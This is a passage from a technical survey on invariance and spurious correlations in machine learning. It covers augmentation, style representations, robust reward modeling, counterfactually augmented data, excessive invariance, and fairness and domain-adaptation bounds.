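Altering training pictures in this way is called data augmentation. Developers often treat it as a routine way to get more data, but the theorem implies that choosing the alterations also means deciding what the model should ignore. Whatever the alterations change becomes style, and the rest becomes content. Random rotation is harmless for photographs of cells, but it removes the difference between a 6 and a 9.

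Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested common augmentations on rendered scenes with seven classes of object. Because they controlled the renderer, they could also make true counterfactual pairs by changing a hidden variable and rendering the scene again. They measured how well the representation predicted the object's class and how much of the variance in background colour it explained.

| What differs between the views | Accuracy for object class | Background colour explained |
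|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% | 1% |
| Small crops | 14% | 100% |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 2% |
| Rendered again with other colours | 100% | 0% |
| Rendered again with other positions | 100% | 97% |

With crops alone, the encoder learned the background colour and nothing about the object, since 14% is chance for seven classes. Two crops from one picture share the background colour, so it counts as content, and it is probably the easiest feature for matching them. Adding colour distortion made the background colour useless for matching, and the encoder learned the object instead.

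In theory, the encoder should have kept the class when trained on crops alone, because it should keep everything the views share. One reason it didn't may be that a small crop can cut the object out of the picture, so that the views no longer share the class. Rendering the scene again with the object in another position preserved both the class and the background colour. Cropping is therefore only a rough substitute for changing an object's position, and von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to alter a finished picture in a way that leaves a particular variable unchanged.

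### Separating writing style from topic

In text, the developer can reverse the roles of content and style. A model that compares authors should respond to how a text is written and ignore its topic. Earlier researchers trained such models on forum posts, assuming that posts by the same author share a style and posts by different authors don't. They chose posts from different forums to vary the topic. But an author may write about the same game in two forums, and the model can then match the posts by topic instead of style.

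Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, replaced or supplemented the forum posts with artificial sentences:

1. They chose 40 features of style, such as the active voice, contractions, a formal tone and emojis.
2. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences on varied topics. Both sentences in a pair say nearly the same thing, but only one has the feature, or has it more strongly.
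3. From these pairs, the researchers built about 320,000 triplets. The anchor and the positive example both have the feature but come from different pairs, so they share a style and differ in topic. The negative example lacks the feature. In half of the triplets it paraphrases the anchor, and in the other half it paraphrases the positive example.
4. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the triplets.

Suppose the anchor is "I loved the red coat" and the positive example is "We measured the rainfall". The negative example could be "The red coat was loved by me", which has the anchor's topic but uses the passive voice. A model that groups sentences by topic would put the anchor closest to the negative example, which is the wrong answer. For representations f, the loss on each triplet is

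max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.1).

The loss is zero only if the anchor a is closer to the positive example p than to the negative example n by at least 0.1. Each triplet thus combines a change of topic, which should not affect the representation, with a change of style, which should.

The strictest test uses sentences that people wrote. The model has to match an anchor to a sentence with the same style and a different meaning, rather than to a paraphrase of the anchor in another style. RoBERTa without this training was right 5% of the time, the best earlier style model 22%, a model trained on forum posts and artificial triplets 29%, and one trained on artificial triplets alone 31%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best model usually chose the paraphrase. It did much better on formality (73%) than on contractions (22%) or emojis (7%).

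The training also had some effect on features it didn't include. When Patel and colleagues left the five tested features out of training, the score fell from 31% to 22%, and when they also left out related features, it fell to 18%. The mixed model had an average AUROC of 0.64 at deciding whether two documents had the same author, compared with 0.57 for the better of two earlier style models.

### Pairs for reward models

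A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The better answers are often also longer or more neatly formatted, so the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length or formatting.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduce a method called Crome that adds both signal pairs and tied pairs:

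1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to change one attribute at a time. It improves a weak answer or damages a strong one, and the better version gets the label "preferred".
3. The researchers take two answers to the same question, original or rewritten, and attach them to an unrelated question. Both are now useless, so the label is "tie".
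4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and train on these together with the original data.

If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function, the loss on a pair with a preferred answer is −log σ(Δ), which falls as the preferred answer's lead grows. The loss on a tied pair is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when Δ = 0.

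The tied pairs correct a side effect of the rewriting. An answer with more facts is usually longer, so the rewritten pairs alone could teach the model to reward length. Suppose two answers explain vaccination, one briefly and one at length. If the question is changed to how to mend a bicycle, neither answers it, so they still differ in length but not in quality. Nobody has to list the nuisance variables, because the tied pairs contain whatever irrelevant differences the answers have.

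The table compares the RewardBench scores of reward models based on Gemma-2-9B. RewardBench tests how often a model ranks the better answer higher. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
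| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |

Crome also had the best average with two other base models, though its lead over RRM was only 1.1 points with Qwen2.5-7B. Every variant with tied pairs did better than one with only the rewritten answers, which supports the argument that signal pairs alone can mislead.

The evidence that Crome makes reward models ignore nuisances is more mixed. Another benchmark, reWordBench, alters questions and answers without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than the other methods on 21 of 23 such alterations. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower, so much of the sensitivity remained. One possible reason is that a model can satisfy the tied pairs by recognising that both answers are off topic, and still reward length when answers are on topic.

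Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised model, the error in estimating what makes answers good grows only with the logarithm of the number of nuisances. The proof assumes that changing a quality attribute doesn't change any nuisance. Rewriting an answer for accuracy often breaks this assumption by changing its length, so they add the tied pairs.

### Reviews rewritten by hand

Researchers made signal pairs by hand before language models could write them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and positive reviews as negative ones. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some replaced "captivating" with "mind numbing", and others put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. The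 study cost about $10,800 and produced 2,440 rewritten reviews and several thousand rewritten sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task that MNLI tests.

The table shows accuracy on original and rewritten reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network trained from scratch.

| Training reviews | LSTM, original | LSTM, rewritten | BERT, original | BERT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
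| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 rewritten | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The LSTM trained on original reviews did little better than chance on rewritten ones. The reason was visible in simple linear classifiers, which had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Workers left such words in place when they reversed a review's sentiment, so the words no longer predicted sentiment in the combined data.

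Rewritten reviews also helped on other kinds of text. BERT trained on both original and rewritten reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on Twitter posts and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3% when trained on the same number of reviews, all original. But BERT could tell rewritten reviews from original ones 77% of the time, so part of the high accuracy on rewritten reviews may come from the workers' rewriting habits.

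A year later, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reported that adding rewritten sentence pairs to natural language inference training data improved accuracy on text from other sources, but that adding the same number of ordinary pairs improved it just as much. The rewritten pairs sometimes made models worse on examples designed to expose reliance on misleading cues.

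### Why narrow edits leave signals unlearned

Joshi and He attributed the disagreement to the range of the edits. Suppose the first sentence says that two children are eating pizza, and the second, "the two children are eating something", follows from it. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking" to make the second sentence a contradiction. The word "two" appears under both labels, so training on this pair does not teach a model to compare the numbers. The model may then fail to label "three children are eating" as a contradiction. A model trained on ordinary data might have learned to check both the verb and the number.

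They analyse this with a linear model in which the signal and the nuisance are equally strong and all features vary equally within each class. If the edits reverse the whole signal, training gives exactly the predictor that ignores the nuisance. If they reverse only part of it, the rest of the signal becomes as useless for prediction as the nuisance. Without any edited data, the trained model's mean squared distance from the ideal predictor is 0.17, calculated from their equations for data where the nuisance is random. This distance falls to 0.03 if the edits cover nine tenths of the signal's squared strength, but rises to 0.30 if they cover only a quarter, so training on too few kinds of edit can be worse than training on none.

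To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten sentence pairs by type of edit, such as inserting words, replacing single words or adding a negation. They trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples. The table compares training on pairs with inserted words with training on ordinary sentence pairs.

| Test examples | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on inserted words |
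|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Replaced words | 75.2% | 67.8% |
| Negation | 69.3% | 55.0% |

Training on inserted words improved performance on that type of edit but worsened it on the other two. Using more types of edits, with the number of examples held fixed, raised accuracy on sentence pairs from another dataset.

This also helps explain why the benefit depends on the amount of data and the model. Rewritten pairs beat ordinary ones only up to about 2,000 examples, probably because more ordinary data adds new signals while workers keep making the same kinds of edit. On the other collection, rewritten pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which was pretrained more extensively, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

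The workers' habits also strengthened the existing correlation between words such as "not" and contradictions. Training on rewritten data lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7% on examples that contain a negation but no contradiction. So signal pairs, which are meant to cancel nuisances, can add one if the editors always change the signal in the same way.

### Wider edits and training on pairs

As an alternative to minimal edits, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to write looser versions of film reviews with the opposite verdict. Models trained on these did better on most other kinds of text than models trained on hand-edited reviews. Models trained on the hand-edited reviews still did better on tests that were also edited by hand, which suggests that scores on such tests partly reflect familiarity with the editing.

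*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to the loss. A linear classifier that starts with all weights at zero gives both members of a signal pair a probability of one half. The first training step raises each weight in proportion to the feature's value in the positive text and lowers it in proportion to the value in the negative text. Unedited features have the same value in both texts, so the two updates cancel and only the weights of edited features change.

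Qiu and colleagues' remedy adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. It compares each text with its own edited version and with unrelated texts that have the other label. The unrelated texts differ in many more words, so separating them rewards the model for using features that the editor left alone. With both kinds of edited pairs that Kaushik and colleagues collected, the method beat every alternative tested on three of four datasets from other sources, for each of four language models. Qiu and colleagues describe some gains as slight.

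Language models have since made edits easy to produce, but the results still depend on the task. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (January 2026) tested edits written by language models in several languages. Training on these edits generally made models more robust on SIB200, a topic classification dataset. On natural language inference, it made models less robust in English, but training on edits in several languages helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

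Counterfactual edits seem to help more when they are checked before training. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (July 2026) studies models that judge opinions about one aspect of a product or service at a time. Accuracy on counterfactual test pairs was 62.8% with the original data, 68.7% after adding edits from a simple prompt, and 74.6% after adding validated edits. On ordinary text, the validated edits raised accuracy only from 87.2% to 88.4%.

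Developers can also let the model's errors determine what to edit. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RePair*, do this for models that search for pictures matching a description. Suppose the description mentions a girl in a red shirt on a particular kind of swing, and the model returns a girl in a red shirt on a different kind. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model checks that the result is really wrong, since the dataset may simply lack a label for a correct match.
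2. An image editor changes only the swing. It makes several versions, and the procedure keeps the one closest to the wrong picture.
3. Training pushes the wrong picture away from the description. The wrong and corrected pictures form a signal pair, because they differ only in the detail that matters.
4. Training also pulls the corrected picture towards the description, as it does with the true match. These two pictures agree on what the description says but differ in other ways, so they work like an approximate nuisance pair.

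The same procedure edits captions when the model returns the wrong text for a picture. On two standard collections of captioned photographs, RePair put the correct match first more often than the other augmentation methods tested, and it used 26% to 75% fewer artificial examples than comparable methods. Further tests linked the gain to using the model's own errors, checking the edits, and combining both kinds of comparison. The two collections contain ordinary photographs, so better search results don't show directly that the model relies less on a nuisance variable.

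## When does invariance remove too much?

Training penalties, balanced data and counterfactual pairs are all used to make a model less sensitive to a nuisance, but they can also make it less sensitive to the signal. A model is excessively invariant when it gives the same output for inputs whose correct labels differ. Tests that change only the background can't detect this error, because a classifier that always outputs "cow" would pass them.

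### Different pictures with the same output

In 2018 most research on adversarial examples studied slight alterations that change a model's answer but not the correct one. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for the reverse. They used an invertible network, which turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers and can reconstruct the picture exactly from that list. The network classified ImageNet pictures using only 1,000 of these numbers, one score for each class. Its error rate of 29.5% was close to that of ResNet-18. The researchers then constructed new pictures in three steps:

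1. They ran two pictures through the network.
2. They combined the 1,000 scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from the other.
3. They ran the network backwards to turn the combined list into a picture.

The image made by combining one picture's scores with another picture's remaining numbers looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A search also found such images for ResNet-152, an ordinary network.

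These artificial combinations don't show how often a classifier makes this error in normal use. In another experiment, closer to the problem of confounded features, they added a single pixel to each handwritten digit in the training set, and the pixel's position revealed the digit. An ordinary network made no errors on pictures with the pixel, but misclassified 73.8% of them once it was removed. By relying on the pixel, the network had become largely invariant to the digit's shape.

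Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss. Let z_s be the scores and z_n the remaining numbers. An invertible network loses no information, so

I(x; y) = I(z_s; y) + I(z_n; y | z_s).

Training increases only the first term. Once the pixel lets the scores predict the label perfectly, the second term is zero, and the shape can stay in z_n. To address this, the researchers trained a second network to predict the label from z_n and trained the main network to make those predictions fail. This reduced the invertible network's error rate on images without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%, but much of the problem remained.

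### Robustness to the wrong changes

A common defence against adversarial examples is to train a model to give the same answer for every picture within a distance ε of a training picture. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that this makes models more vulnerable to alterations that change the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

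Suppose the nearest picture with a different correct label is at distance ε*. If ε is larger than ε*, a model that is robust within ε must get that picture wrong. If ε is smaller, the model may still change its answer after larger alterations that don't affect the correct label. Avoiding both errors requires a distance that always places pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. Anyone with such a distance could already solve the task by looking up the nearest labelled picture.

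The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, changing the brightness of each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. An algorithm altered 100 digits to resemble other digits, and one of the researchers altered 50 by hand. For 37% of the algorithm's pictures and 88% of the handmade ones, at least 70% of the people who judged the picture agreed on a new label.

One network was proven to keep at least 87% accuracy under any change of this size, but its labels matched people's on 63% of the algorithm's pictures and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but accuracy there means matching the original label, even when people now see a different digit. On the pictures where the algorithm changed people's answer, an undefended network's labels matched people's 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five robust networks, some of them designed for other kinds of change.

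Overly robust networks can still score well on ordinary test data if the data contain features that predict the label and are hard to alter. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this dataset, although it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Training with small rotations and shifts made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

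### A task with provable answers

In the digit experiments, people had to judge whether an alteration changed the label. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) avoids this by using a task with provable answers. Its networks receive a graph, which is a set of points joined by weighted edges, and predict which edges belong to its minimum spanning tree. This tree is the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the points.

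Attaching a second graph through a single new edge doesn't change the correct label of any original edge. An edge drops out of the tree only if it is the heaviest on some loop, and one connecting edge creates no new loop. Two connecting edges create a loop through both graphs, so an original edge can drop out. Dong and Qin kept only the two-edge attachments that made an original edge drop out.

They trained a graph transformer to give the same answers before and after one-edge attachments, using extra training examples, a penalty on differences between the outputs, or both. They then tested it on three kinds of edit:

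- one-edge attachments, after which no prediction for an original edge should change;
- two-edge attachments, after which the prediction for one original edge should change;
- a lower weight on an existing edge, which brings that edge into the tree and pushes another out.

| Training | Wrong change after a one-edge attachment | Response to a two-edge attachment | Response to a changed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
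| Ordinary | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Extra examples | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Extra examples and strong penalty | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Strong penalty | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |

Accuracy on unedited graphs was nearly the same in all four cases. An analyst who checked sensitivity only by changing weights would have concluded that invariance training did no harm. The network had learned to ignore attachments, including those that change the answer. None of the training methods included attachments that change a label, so little in training taught the network to distinguish them from attachments that don't. The two-edge attachments also had lighter connecting edges than the one-edge ones, so the number of edges wasn't the only difference.

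The task doesn't force this trade-off. Dong and Qin split each graph into blocks, pieces that stay connected when any single point is removed, and ran the ordinarily trained network on each block separately. A one-edge attachment leaves the original blocks unchanged, so it can't affect the predictions for them. Wrong changes fell to zero, and the response to two-edge attachments was 98.1%. The same method recovered only a small part of the sensitivity lost by the networks trained for invariance. Splitting into blocks requires exact knowledge of the task's structure, which developers don't have for photographs. Still, if they train a model to ignore objects pasted into a picture, they should also test it with pasted objects that change the label.

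Models can also become too invariant without being trained for invariance. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pairs of pictures such as a two-legged ostrich and the same ostrich with a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small open model, answered 138 of the original pictures correctly and kept its answer for 131 of them after the edit. In about half of the cases where it gave the familiar answer, a probe on one of its middle layers assigned most of the probability to the correct count. Similarly, Vo and colleagues found that models correctly counted the legs of animals with an extra leg only 2.12% of the time, although a linear probe on their vision encoders reached 95.26%. The probes may respond to traces of the editing, but these results suggest that the models often encode the change without using it.

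### What independence costs when base rates differ

Some losses are unavoidable with any training method. Suppose that 80% of the people in group A and 20% of those in group B have a positive label. A predictor whose outputs are independent of the group must predict "positive" for the same fraction p of each group.

1. In group A, the predicted share of positives differs from the true share by |0.8 − p|. Each wrong prediction shifts the total by one person, so the error rate is at least |0.8 − p|.
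2. In group B, the error rate is at least |p − 0.2| for the same reason.
3. The sum of the two error rates is therefore at least |0.8 − p| + |p − 0.2|, which is never less than 0.6.

The two groups' error rates sum to at least 60 percentage points, so at least one is 30% or higher. A predictor can reach this minimum by answering "positive" for half of each group, missing positives who make up 30% of group A and wrongly labeling 30% of group B positive. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves in general that the sum is at least the difference between the groups' base rates, meaning their shares of positive labels. If the rates of positive predictions may differ between the groups, the bound falls by the size of that difference.

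A low overall error rate can hide this problem. If group B makes up 5% of the population, a predictor that is always right for group A and wrong for 60% of group B has an overall error rate of only 3%.

The same bound explains most of the accuracy lost by using the wrong penalty on photographs of cows and camels. Cows make up 90% of the pictures with grass and 10% of those with sand, so if a predictor's answers are independent of the background, its error rates on the two backgrounds sum to at least 80 points. Since the two backgrounds are equally common, its accuracy is at most 60%, and the predictor in the earlier example reached 59%.

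In practice, dependence on a nuisance variable can sometimes be greatly reduced with little loss of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. An adversarial penalty cut the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, while the overall error rate rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as strong cut the gap to 2.8 points but raised the error rate to 20.1%.

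### Invariance between environments

Developers often want a model trained in one environment (the source) to work in another (the target) for which they have no labels. A common method is to make the distribution of representations the same in both. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a lower bound on the resulting errors:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [ d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T) ]².

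Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the source and the target, and d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound compares the distributions of the labels, Y_S and Y_T, with those of the representations, Z_S and Z_T. It applies when the label distributions differ at least as much as the representation distributions do.

The bound is about 14 points if the base rates are 80% and 20% and the representations have identical distributions. The argument about groups gives 60 points for the same case, because identical distributions lead to equal shares of positive predictions. The paper acknowledges that its bound isn't always the tightest possible. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses a similar bound to argue that matching representations while minimising the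 source error is "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

Equal base rates don't guarantee success either. In an example from the 2019 paper, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those in the right half are positive. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those in the left half are positive. A simple rule classifies both environments perfectly. A representation that adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs maps both onto the interval from 0 to 1. The two distributions then match, but every value has opposite labels in the two environments, so any classifier's error rates in the two environments sum to 100%.

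The paper also describes networks trained to transfer between three collections of digits in which the ten digits had different frequencies. Accuracy on the target collection rose quickly and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source collection kept improving. The paper suggests matching representations within each label instead, but this is difficult when the target has no labels.

### Two fairness criteria

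The two kinds of independence that training penalties enforce also appear in fairness research, where the nuisance is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute, so the rate of positive predictions must be the same in every group. Equalised odds requires independence only among people with the same true label. Veitch and colleagues point out that their marginal condition, f(X) ⊥ N, is demographic parity and their conditional one, f(X) ⊥ N given Y, is equalised odds.

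The base-rate bound applies only to demographic parity. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B are positive, a perfect predictor violates demographic parity but satisfies equalised odds. But equalised odds treats the recorded label as correct. If past managers gave women unfairly low ratings, a model that predicted those ratings perfectly would satisfy equalised odds and reproduce the unfairness.

Equalised odds also conflicts with the plausible requirement that a positive prediction be equally reliable in every group. Suppose a predictor is right for 90% of the positive people and 90% of the negative people in both groups. A positive prediction is then correct 97% of the time in group A but only 69% in group B, because group B has many more negative people, so more of its positive predictions are false. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) cites a proof by Chouldechova that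 no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can meet both requirements when base rates differ.

Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant prediction satisfies either demographic parity or equalised odds, depending on how the data arose. They leave open whether choosing a fairness criterion this way is ethically sound.

### When the same variable is evidence

Whether a variable is a nuisance can depend on a single word in the question. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) tested vision-language models on pictures of objects in unusual colours. When asked what colour *this* object was, all of the models were right more than 80% of the time. When asked what colour *most* such objects are, they often gave the colour in the picture, which is the signal for the first question but a nuisance for the second.

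A feature's correlation with the label doesn't show whether the feature is a nuisance. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, discusses reviews such as "the pizza was amazing", in a collection where both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the label unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A word can also matter without being correlated with the label. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain "not", the word alone predicts nothing, but adding it to a sentence still reverses the label. Achille and Soatto's definition would count "not" as a nuisance in such a collection. Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

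The same context can be useful in one situation and misleading in another:

| Context | Useful if | Misleading if |
|---|---|---|
| Background in wildlife photographs | Fixed cameras keep photographing the same habitats | Ecologists are looking for animals outside their usual habitat |
| Hospital of origin in diagnosis | Each hospital keeps treating similar patients | A hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat other patients |
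| Compression traces in detecting generated images | The traces come from the generator and survive sharing | Someone saves the picture again in another format |

Context contains real information, which is most valuable when the signal is unclear. A blurred shape on a pasture is more likely to be a cow than the same shape elsewhere. But a model that relies on context fails on unusual cases, which may be the ones that matter most. It can also fail on many cases at once, for example on every scan from a hospital that has replaced its scanner.

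In the cow example, the best predictor for the natural photographs still has lower log loss than shape alone when the context changes, as long as the background matches the animal more than about 75% of the time. A developer should use the background if they expect the match rate to stay above that level, and leave it out otherwise.

Sometimes a developer can keep the context separate instead of discarding it. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is nine times as common in patients with a disease as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule, seeing the shadow multiplies the odds of disease by nine. The probability of disease then rises to 90% in a hospital where half of the patients have the disease, and to 50% in one where a tenth do. A model that gave patients with the shadow the same probability in both hospitals would be wrong in at least one of them. If the model outputs only the factor of nine,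 each hospital can apply its own base rate and update it when its patients change. This also prevents a doctor who already knows the base rate from counting it twice.

Whether compression traces are a nuisance depends on the task. Stojnić and colleagues treated them as one because they studied object recognition, but a detector of generated images may need them. However, if all the real photographs in its training set are JPEG files and all the generated ones are PNG files, the detector can learn the file format instead of traces of the generator. Anyone could then deceive it by converting the file, so developers have to consider deliberate changes as well as accidental ones.

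Even a perfectly stable correlation may be an unacceptable reason for a decision. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, propose "selective invariance", which blocks only the unacceptable causal paths from a protected attribute to a prediction. A medical model could then use real gender differences in disease risk without using gender to discriminate. A correct causal graph can show which paths exist, but people still have to decide which are acceptable. For instance, a bank might find that an applicant's neighbourhood predicts repayment equally well every year, and still refuse to use it because applicants should be judged on their own finances. The bank would then have to accept less accurate predictions.
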